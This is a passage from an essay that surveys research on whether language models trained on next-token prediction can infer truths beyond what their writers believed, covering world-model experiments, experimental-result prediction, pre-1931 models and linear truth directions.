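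The loss also counts every bit equally, whatever the bit is about. Ward A, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing the model wants to know whether it will predict "Kenya", but a bit saved on "rainy" lowers the loss by as much as a bit saved on "Kenya".

Sharan and colleagues proved that a predictor can do well on average while ignoring most of the past. The best predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols has an average loss within *I*/ℓ bits of the best possible, where *I* is the mutual information between the past and the future of the sequence. If *I* is 1,000 bits, a predictor that sees 10,000 symbols can come within 0.1 bits per symbol of the best possible loss. It could in principle be just a table of what usually follows each string, though the table would be impossibly large. In the program with the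 secret positions, finding them lowers the total loss on a line by only about 0.5%, because the loss on the 100 random bits is the same either way.

Sharan and colleagues see this as partly bad news, because it means average loss may be a poor measure for tasks that depend on long-range structure. It gives too much weight to predicting common words such as "a" and "the", so they suggest giving more weight to rarer words. The same weakness affects the argument about truth, since a model can achieve a very good average loss even if it gets the few tokens that depend on unknown facts wrong.

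### More intelligence without more truth

Much of the extra difficulty in Yudkowsky's cases lies in identifying the writer or working out what the writer had in mind. "Mongo" was one speaker's whim, and Yudkowsky says that working out exactly who is talking seems noticeably harder than just saying the word. A hashed text is whatever someone chose to hash. In noisy parity, the secret positions are a fact about the program, and finding them doesn't help a predictor with anything else. Factoring is different, because a model that could do it could also factor numbers that nobody has factored before, although the writer of the list already knew the answers on it.

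With common misconceptions, too, a model lowers its loss by modelling the writer rather than by learning the truth. A model that could tell from the spelling and tone of a few words whether someone believed that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis might be better at this than any human reader. That skill would make it repeat the myth more reliably whenever the context suggested that the writer believed it.

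The skills a model develops for understanding writers could plausibly help it judge whether what they say is true, since both involve drawing conclusions from scattered evidence. But the difficulty of prediction doesn't guarantee this. Training rewards a model for using those skills to work out the facts only where the facts affect the text that comes next, as they do in the results section of a paper but not in another retelling of a myth.

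## Text that depends on the facts and text that depends on beliefs

A passage rewards a model for working out a fact if the text would have been different had the fact been different and the writer's prior beliefs the same. For example, a nurse who expects a normal temperature still writes 39.4 if the thermometer shows 39.4°C. Text that changes with the facts in this way is *fact-dependent*, while *belief-dependent* text stays the same whatever the facts are, because the writer's existing beliefs determine it.

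The sceptic's independence argument holds fixed the writer's beliefs at the time of writing, after the nurse has read the thermometer. This test holds fixed only her beliefs before she read it. Text is fact-dependent if *I*(*W*; *T* | *B*₀) is greater than zero, where *B*₀ stands for those earlier beliefs.

| Text | Change in the facts | Does the text change? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer log | The room is warmer | Yes, whatever anyone believes |
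| Results section of a paper | The drug doesn't work | Usually |
| Record of share prices | Buyers pay less | Yes |
| Output of a program | The correct sum is different | Yes, if the program works |
| Games between chess engines | A different move wins | Usually |
| Doctor's case notes | The patient has no fever | Yes for the temperature, less reliably for the diagnosis |
| Textbook | A standard result is false | Rarely |
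| Health folklore | A remedy doesn't work | Hardly ever |
| Religious teaching | There is no afterlife | No |

The same text can depend on one fact but only on people's beliefs about another. A record of share prices depends on what buyers paid, but what they paid for shares in a mining company depends on how much gold they believed was in the ground. Likewise, a sermon is good evidence of what the congregation believes but poor evidence about the afterlife.

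Whether a text depends on the facts also depends on how far back you hold beliefs fixed. A textbook author mostly repeats what earlier researchers found, and would have learned something else if those researchers' experiments had come out differently. Textbooks therefore pass on facts second-hand. Some folklore does too, since people presumably kept using willow bark for pain because it helped.

Text that depends on the facts can still be wrong. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, the readings in its log will rise and fall exactly with the temperature, but every reading will be wrong.

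One document often contains both kinds of text. Suppose a paper reports that 41 of 80 patients recovered with a treatment and 39 of 80 without it. Those numbers depend on what happened to the patients. In the discussion section, the authors may call the result "promising", and if they believed in the treatment from the start, they might have written that whether the difference was two patients or ten. A model that predicts the whole paper has to learn about the treatment to predict the numbers and about the authors to predict the discussion.

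### Nardo's argument

Nardo disputes the sceptic's view that people are the only source of text in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("GPT-N" means some future language model). Nardo first gives the sceptic's argument that a model can predict the internet without knowing the genome of the next pandemic virus, because nobody knows it and so it isn't on the internet. Nardo replies that the entire universe wrote the internet, and "humans are just the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard". On this view, perfect prediction requires modelling the whole process that produced the text, including everything its writers interact with.

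Nardo's example is Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. If the training text includes many games between copies of Stockfish, a model can lower its loss by learning to play at Stockfish's level, even though a person typed the moves. Anyone could then use the model as a chess engine by giving it the opening of a game between two Stockfish engines and playing the move it predicts next.

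Nardo doesn't claim that any real model will learn this, since the model's design may not allow it, only that "humans wrote all the text" doesn't imply a limit at human ability. That seems right. The engine's moves reach the internet without depending on anyone's beliefs about chess, so the chain from facts to evidence to beliefs to text can skip beliefs.

But the example is better evidence about ability than about truth. Stockfish is in effect another writer, so a model that predicts its games perfectly will reproduce its mistakes. The context also has to indicate that Stockfish is playing. Given the opening of a game between two beginners, the model should predict bad moves.

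One commenter on the post pointed out that training on a good collection of chess games had not produced even human-level play without something extra, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. Another mentioned Maia, a family of chess networks that each learn from the games of people at one skill level. As far as that commenter knew, the weaker networks play much better than the people they learned from, probably because random errors cancel out. This is the voting effect again, which doesn't require games by stronger players.

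A third commenter suggested the results sections of scientific papers, noting that people wouldn't need to run experiments if they could predict the results. These sections suit Sutskever's argument better than chess does, because no human or machine writer knew the results in advance.

### Doctors who record a disease they don't understand

Reeves gives a medical version in the newsletter post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), and credits the idea to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories for a new disease that none of them understands. One doctor records that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A model reading the history has to predict the fever before it appears in the text. A weak model guesses "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". Reeves argues that a model that keeps improving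 at such predictions will eventually build a theory of the disease, which could also predict which medicine will help.

*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the example of a report on a patient who becomes confused and starts to tremble. The report then describes the level of ammonia found in the patient's blood, and whether the next word is "elevated" or "normal" depends on how much ammonia was there.

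The word also depends on the doctor. Doctors order an ammonia test when they suspect ammonia is the problem, and they are probably more likely to mention a result that explains the symptoms. A model could predict this word fairly well by learning doctors' habits, and only the remaining improvement would require knowledge of the liver.

A theory may predict case histories well without explaining the disease. If every patient in the records both farms bats and drinks from the same well, the theory that bats cause the disease and the theory that the water does predict the same notes. More records like these won't help the model tell which theory is right. It needs a record of a patient who farms bats but drinks from somewhere else.

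Reeves's claim about medicine requires even more. Suppose doctors give a drug to 80 of 100 severe cases and 20 of 100 mild ones. Among severe cases, 40% die with the drug and 50% without it. Among mild cases, 5% die with it and 10% without. The drug helps both groups, but 33 of the 100 patients who take it die, compared with 18 of the 100 who don't. If the notes don't show how ill each patient was, the best prediction after "we gave the drug" is that the patient is more likely to die, and a model that makes this prediction hasn't learned whether the drug works.

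Journals also leave out some results. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of a useless remedy, and by chance 5 of them appear to show that it works. If journals publish those 5 and 10 of the other 95, a third of the published trials favour the remedy. A model with the lowest possible loss will assign a probability of one third to a published trial being favourable. It could learn about the missing trials from registries, where researchers announce trials before starting them, but not from the journals alone.

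Fabricated data is worse because it looks like text that depends on the facts, when it really depends on what the researcher wanted to find. A model might learn to recognize invented numbers, which would at least keep it from treating them as evidence.

### Predicting experimental results

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested models on findings that were new to the models. Their benchmark, BrainBench, uses abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, neuroscientists wrote a second version that had a substantially different result but still read coherently. The version with lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, so the test uses only next-token probabilities.

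The models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts and 50% for guessing. Counting only human answers in the top fifth for self-rated expertise raised the human score to 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Base models did better than their chat versions, so the skill seems to come from pretraining.

The models don't appear to have memorized the papers. A memorized passage is much easier for a model to predict than for an ordinary compression program to compress. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as drafts before training ended.

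When Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences that differed, accuracy fell sharply. It also fell when they swapped in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. They conclude that the models combined the background and methods with the result. But scientists write the whole abstract after they know the result, and the opening sentences usually lead up to it. A model could gain a lot by noticing which ending suits the opening, and that fit partly reflects how scientists tell a story. The experts had the same clues, though Shlegeris and colleagues showed that people are much worse than models at predicting text in general.

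*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. It remains unclear how many of those patterns reflect how brains work rather than how abstracts are written.

BrainBench also compares models with individual experts, which is an easier standard than the experts' combined judgment. If experts were each right 63.4% of the time and made their errors independently, a majority vote among nine of them would be right 80% of the time. Real experts share expectations, so their vote would probably be less accurate. The models' errors were at least different from people's. The correlation between an item's difficulty for a model and its difficulty for experts was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models.

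*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which models have to produce a result exactly instead of choosing between two. The results come from materials science and gene regulation, and all are newer than the models' training data. The study also trained models on data with different proportions of *monofacts*, facts that appear only once, and identifies that proportion as a key factor in how much a model can discover. This fits the earlier calculation that working out a truth lowers the loss most on questions that few other people have answered.

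*InquiTree* (2026) is less encouraging. It compares AI research agents on papers from before and after their training data ended, drawn from a pool of 30. It concludes that current models retrieve and combine existing work well but can't yet extrapolate robustly. This doesn't contradict BrainBench, because the task covers much more of the research process than picking a result, which is what BrainBench tests.

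Even a simple instrument log can be hard to predict in detail. In *LLMs predict my coffee*, several models predicted the readings of a thermometer in a mug of hot water as it cooled. The author judged that they "were all OK, but none were great". The water cooled faster than predicted at first and more slowly towards the end.

### Predictions from clinical notes

The closest real test of the doctors example is NYUTron, a language model that New York University researchers described in *Nature*. According to Freethink, they trained it on notes from the records of more than 380,000 patients, about 4.1 billion words. Six physicians and NYUTron predicted which of 20 patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The physicians' median score was 62.8% and NYUTron's score was 77.8%, though the most senior physician beat the model.

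However, after training NYUTron on the text of the notes, the researchers fine-tuned it on recorded outcomes, such as whether each patient died in hospital or was readmitted. The results show that the notes contain information about patients' futures that most of the six physicians didn't extract, but not that predicting doctors' text would have been enough to extract it, because the fine-tuning trained the model directly on the facts in question.

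Some of that information may be the doctors' own judgement. A note in which the doctor sounds worried is evidence about both the patient and the doctor. One of the other outcomes, whether an insurer would refuse a claim, is a human decision rather than a fact about the patient's body.

### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before some date could provide a much stronger test, because people now know facts that no writer of the period knew. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Developers have to train such models from scratch. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a modern model to pretend it has an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later events.

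The largest attempt that its developers knew of is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions such as the helicopter or the Turing machine, but they report no discovery so far. Their closest result comes from a test of programming, a skill that nobody had in 1930. After seeing a few example programs, their models solved a small share of problems, always with one-line programs or slight changes to an example. In one case, talkie changed a plus to a minus to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

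Talkie's answers about the future sound like its sources. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports its prediction that a second world war is unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Talkie also predicts that steamships in 2026 will link London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five, so talkie seems to have repeated an older writer's forecast instead of extending the trend.

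Later text had also leaked into the training data, which can happen when an old book carries a modern preface or a library records the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the larger version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. It still predicts that there will be no second world war, perhaps because a few leaked pages don't outweigh everything that people wrote in the 1920s about lasting peace.

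Other developers have had the same trouble. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that a model trained on London text from 1800 to 1875 still writes "Digitized by Google". They filtered the text for their own TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, more strictly to remove things like library stamps and web addresses, but they don't claim to have removed every leak. Hla discloses in the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900. Hla also plans to train the cleaner version with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery, so any success would be due partly to rewards and not only to prediction.

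Developers often check a model's cutoff by measuring how much descriptions of historical events surprise it. Talkie's surprise rises after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. TypewriterLM's surprise is also higher for events after its cutoff, while that of a modern model, used as a control, stays fairly flat. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, notes that a rise in surprise should be compared with such a control. Even with a control, a rise is weak evidence that no later text got into the training data, since talkie shows a rise even though some later text did leak in.

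Neither talkie nor TypewriterLM has been shown to reach a truth that was unknown in its period. But both models are too weak for this to be strong evidence that it can't be done. Talkie does worse than a model of the same design trained on modern web text, even on questions that made sense in 1930, and errors in scanning old pages slow its learning. If a stronger model did seem to succeed, its developers would first have to rule out that later text had leaked into its training data.

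General relativity would be hard to derive even for a strong model trained on clean text. By 1911, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Text reporting this discrepancy depended on the facts and conflicted with what its writers believed about gravity. But memorizing one odd number is much easier than deriving a new theory of gravity, so pretraining would do very little to push a model toward one.

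### When records correct a myth

Even if a model learns a truth from records, it may not apply it to a myth it has learned from ordinary talk. Suppose thousands of forum posts say that onion syrup shortens colds, which it doesn't, and the training text also includes one trial:

| Treatment | Patients | Recovered within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar syrup | 200 | 121 |
| *Allium cepa* extract | 200 | 118 |

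After the first row, a model that predicts no effect from the extract puts the recovery rate at about 60%, and its loss on the number 118 is about 4 bits. A model that predicts the effect claimed in the posts might put the rate at 80%, and its loss would be about 37 bits. The accurate prediction therefore lowers the loss by about 33 bits.

But the model can save those bits by learning that trials of *Allium cepa* extract find no effect. Learning this doesn't change how it predicts the posts, whose writers will keep praising onion syrup. To correct the myth, the model has to recognize that *Allium cepa* is the onion and that the trials measured the effect the posts describe. A person who read both would see this at once, but the model can predict each kind of text without making the connection.

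Making the connection improves prediction when some other text depends on both. Suppose someone who believes in onion syrup catches a cold, takes the syrup on Monday, and records the symptoms in a diary each day. The belief explains why the writer took the syrup, but the symptoms depend on whether it works. A model that applies the trial's results to the diary will predict Thursday's cough better than one that relies on the posts.

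A large collection of remedies would provide a stronger reward. Suppose the text includes forum posts and a trial for each of 100 folk remedies, the posts praise all of them equally, and 10 of them work. A model that uses the posts to predict the trials will learn that praise carries no information about the result. It then reads about another remedy of the same kind, which everyone praises and nobody has tested. Its best prediction is that a trial would find no effect, with a probability of 90%, although every writer who mentions the remedy says that it works. This is the most promising route from records to a truth that the writers on a subject have missed. (It would give the wrong rate if journals left out the failures.)

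It is less certain whether real models take this route. When Krasheninnikov, Li and their colleagues fine-tuned models, the models came to favour sources that agreed with most of the other text. If thousands of posts praise onion syrup and one table contradicts them, the same tendency could lead a model to discount the table. For some beliefs, such as those about an afterlife, there are also no trials or logs to compare with what people say.

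## Whether accurate predictors build models of the world

Someone who connects onion syrup with *Allium cepa* uses one picture of the onion to understand both kinds of text. The equivalent for a language model is a *world model*, an internal representation of the situation a text describes, which the model uses to predict the text. Sutskever's argument depends on low loss leading to a world model. Researchers have tested this mostly on small networks trained on games, routes and orbits, because in those domains they know the exact facts behind every token.

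### How researchers look for one

One way to test whether a network models the world is to train a probe on its activations, as Joshi and colleagues did with their simulated writers. In a board game, the probe must locate the pieces. Because the moves determine the position, a powerful probe might compute it from the moves even if the network doesn't. Researchers therefore also try the same probe on an untrained network, and they trust simple probes more than complex ones.

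An *intervention* tests whether the network uses what the probe detects. Researchers change the activations until the probe's output indicates a different position, let the network continue, and check whether its predictions fit the new position.

Researchers can also test for a world model using predictions alone. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the same moves are legal afterwards. A network that accepts a continuation after one sequence but rejects it after the other is not predicting from a single consistent position.

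High accuracy is a much weaker test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of one seventh predicts legal moves in more than 99% of positions. If the players chose columns at random, its loss would also be close to the lowest possible.

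### Othello and chess

In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. A disc's colour can therefore depend on many later moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, without showing the board or stating the rules.

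The move the network rated most probable was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The network hadn't simply memorized games, because one trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well, with 0.02% illegal moves.

A linear probe got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the activations to flip one disc in the network's internal board and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, which is good evidence that the network used its internal board to predict moves rather than relying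 on memorized games.

Later work strengthened the result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the board has a linear representation after all. A linear probe can recover it if discs are labelled as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

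Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network to predict the next character in records of real chess games. The network represented both the board position and the players' skill, so it had a world model and a writer model. Adding a "skill" direction to its activations raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. This is a little like Sutskever's idea of asking a model what a wiser person would do, although a higher win rate doesn't mean the network outplayed the best players in its training data.

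But a network may keep only as much information about the board as it needs to predict which moves are legal next. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took networks that could already predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

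### Places, dates and a hidden city

Large language models also represent some facts about the real world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places in the world, the United States and New York City from Llama-2 models' activations on the places' names. They did the same for the death years of historical figures, the release dates of films and other works, and the publication dates of news headlines. They also found individual neurons that respond to place or time, and used simple interventions to check that these neurons matter to the model's predictions.

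Gurnee and Tegmark say that such a map is only an ingredient of a world model and does not capture causes and change. An accurate map also doesn't show that a model is more accurate than the writers it learned from, because writers are mostly right about where places are. A harder test would use places whose locations people often get wrong, such as Reno, which is slightly west of Los Angeles, though many people assume it is east.

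In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments that bear most directly on whether a model can exceed its sources. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between a known city and a place identified only by a code, such as "City 50337". They used five such places, including Paris and Lagos, with 5,045 examples for each. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't identify a place from a nearby city. No example named the place or its country.

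Afterwards, the models named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. When asked which food people eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the other options, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. Putting up to 200 of the examples in a prompt worked much worse, which suggests the models identified the cities during training rather than when asked.

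This resembles the earlier case of a thousand people mentioning their grandmothers' knuckles. Each statement is trivial, and its writer doesn't have to know which city it describes. Polling the writers or deferring to the best-informed one would not identify the city, because none of them has named it.

Compression helps explain the result. Identifying one city among 10,000 takes about 13 bits. If knowing the city saved only one bit on each of the 5,045 examples, the total saving would be nearly 400 times as large. Pretraining text is much less concentrated. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that its many irrelevant documents could make this kind of inference harder, although they think the text's variety might help.

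The same method worked for other hidden facts, though unreliably:

- After training on the inputs and outputs of simple functions, models could often write out the function, such as *x* + 14. They struggled with more complicated ones.
- After training on individual coin tosses, models could partly distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. Reliably telling these apart takes at least 122 tosses. The models' stated probabilities were poor, but they were enough to identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on.
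- After training on whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even, models gave the correct hidden values an average probability of 80%. This resembles the puzzle of the secret positions, but without the noise that makes that puzzle so hard.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four of the tasks they tried with both models.

These experiments don't show the strong case, in which a model is right about something every writer gets wrong. Nobody in the training text wrongly claimed that City 50337 was Lyon. The model had also already learned where Paris is from text by people who knew, and only had to connect a new label to it. A person with a globe could have done the same, since exact distances to three suitable cities determine a location.

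### Taxi rides in Manhattan

In the main experiment of their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW". They trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and one on random walks.

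All three networks predicted legal turns almost 100% of the time. The first network found the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. But the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

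The networks trained on shortest routes were also fragile. Replacing 1% of the first network's turns with random legal ones reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute what this shows about the random-walk network. They found that the network represents nearly every intersection, and good evidence that it also represents the streets between them. When they edited its activations to change the taxi's represented position to an intersection next to the destination, the network usually output the turn that led from there to the destination. They conclude that its map is accurate but that it sometimes misrepresents the taxi's position on the map.

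According to Beckmann and colleagues, this happens because the representations of thousands of intersections overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, the network can confuse that position with another and choose a turn that is legal only at the other. The signal was weakest late in long rides when the destination was still far away, a situation that was common in the tests but very rare in training.

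They also question the consistency test. The network correctly placed both routes at the same intersection in all 146 pairs they inspected, although 94 of those pairs failed the test. Strengthening the correct position throughout a ride raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the consistency score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. The network may therefore have problems besides losing track of its position.

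The reply doesn't rescue the other two networks. This table combines results from both studies:

| Training routes | Valid routes with 1% random detours | Consistency score (1 is perfect) | Intersections a probe identifies at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 69% | 0.10 | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 52% | 0.05 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99.6% |

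(Vafa and colleagues' own probe had found the current intersection more than 90% of the time in all three networks, but that figure averages over positions in the routes, not over intersections.)

Beckmann and colleagues found that the networks trained on shortest routes had a poor map of the streets, but represented the direction of the destination and used it to choose turns. This partial world model was enough to predict nearly every turn in the kind of route the networks had trained on.

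### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation that also covers falling objects and tides. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer would take the same step. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. (*R*² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

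They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The search found a different, nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

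The network did not need that law to predict its training data accurately. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse, and fitting the ellipse and calculating the planet's speed along it would have been enough.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the conditions under which a transformer does represent forces. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so their network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, so they used fewer intervals or plain numbers instead. With plain numbers, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed this.

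The network still didn't learn about forces when it was given 100 earlier positions. A linear probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When the network was given only the last two positions, the probe could read off the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two successive positions show roughly where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to predict its next position using Newton's law.

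The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits with lower loss than the one that encoded the force in Newton's law, because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise. Language models generally have long contexts, which could favour curve fitting for the same reason. The researchers chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, so their method would be hard to apply to a law that nobody knows. Their evidence comes from linear probes, which don't show that the network used the force to make its predictions.

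An ellipse accurately describes these orbits, so the network hadn't learned anything false. But an ellipse would be of little use for predicting the path of a rocket that fires its engines.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Anyone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time* can also say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't. They fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities that always gave the name before the description. When given the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

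A model that represented the fact itself should be able to use it in either direction. Training on statements in one order doesn't reward this, because the description never comes first. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even trillions of tokens don't solve the problem, because many facts are rare. A rare fact may well appear in only one order.

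The failure depends on how developers train the model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which predicts the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in missing stretches of text. On one test of reversed facts, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training on each text forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact.

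The reversal curse did not fully apply to the hidden functions in *Connecting the Dots*. Models that had only seen inputs followed by outputs could work out an input from an output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest this was because the functions were simple and the models already knew how to invert them. A model can use a general rule to work out the reverse direction, but it can't do this with an isolated fact. Many of the truths that could correct a misconception are isolated facts, and a model may have learned them only in the direction in which a textbook stated them.

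### What would favour one model over a patchwork

Varied training data seems to matter most. The random-walk network had a much better map than the network of the same size trained on varied shortest routes. It also had nearly three times as many tokens, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Othello fits the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues found that the network trained on random games passed their consistency tests, while one trained on championship games failed to treat most pairs of openings that led to the same board alike. (The championship network had far fewer games to learn from.)

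Random play and random walks reach situations that purposeful players and drivers avoid, and shortcuts that usually work are more likely to fail there. Most human writing is also purposeful, so it can leave out the cases where a shortcut would fail. For example, thousands of posts say that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, but few describe the joints of someone who has cracked their knuckles for sixty years.

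As with tokens that depend on unknown facts, rare failures hardly affect the average loss. In the random-walk data, about 0.1% of positions were both deep into a ride and far from the destination, so five extra bits of loss at each one would raise the average by only 0.005 bits per token.

An additional training task can improve a network's model of the world. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. On the Manhattan routes, all their networks predicted legal turns perfectly, but the one with the extra task had a more consistent map. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of equal size, a probe recovered 95% of the streets from the one trained with the extra task and 82% from the one trained on next tokens alone.

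More training can also turn a partial model into a better one. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller random-walk network learned legal turns and the direction of the destination before it learned to tell individual intersections apart. A network that groups together positions with the same legal moves, as the Othello networks did, may therefore learn to distinguish them with more training.

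The strongest pressure on a language model to learn a law is probably that the law, like true arithmetic, helps to predict text on many subjects. Ellipses are enough to predict planetary orbits, but gravity would also help to predict text about tides, falling objects and spacecraft. However, human writers make mistakes, whereas every route, random game and simulated orbit in these experiments followed the rules, so the networks never had to represent a fact that their training text got wrong.

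## Whether models represent truth apart from common belief

A model that represents where Reno and Los Angeles are has the information needed to check the sentence "Reno is west of Los Angeles", which is true but sounds wrong to many people. But the model might not use that information, or have any general way of distinguishing true sentences from false ones. One such way would be a *truth direction*, a direction in the model's internal activations along which true statements on any subject score higher than false ones. Linear probes have found directions that fit this description fairly well. However, most statements that people write down as facts are both true and widely believed, so a direction that tracks common belief would look much the same.

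### Why prediction could produce a truth signal

Pretraining doesn't directly reward a model for judging whether a sentence it has read is true, but it could do so indirectly if the truth of that sentence helps to predict the next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. The idea is close to the persona hypothesis but doesn't require truthful writers to share a style.

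The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled "certainly false". Two mentions from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. In "The bridge did not collapse", the collapse counts as false even though the sentence may be true.

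Their main experiments used artificial data. Each example has four tokens (subject, attribute, subject, attribute), such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorized the correct attributes can tell from the first pair whether to expect a correct attribute in the second.

Suppose 99% of examples are true and there are 512 possible attributes. After a wrong first attribute, a model that ignores the mistake gives each wrong second attribute a probability of 1 in 51,200, for a loss of 15.6 bits. A model that notices the mistake gives all 512 attributes equal probability, for a loss of 9 bits. It saves 6.6 bits on 1% of examples and 0.014 bits on the rest, or about 0.08 bits on average. With a very large number of attributes, the average saving is

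*H*₂(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the examples are false.

### How a one-layer model marks a false statement

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a transformer with a single layer, simple enough to show how it detects a false pair. In the simplest version, every token has its own direction in the model's internal space, and the model learns only one matrix. It works as follows:

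1. For the subject "France", the matrix adds the attribute it has memorized, Paris, and subtracts France.
2. For the attribute "Paris", it does the reverse, adding France and subtracting Paris.
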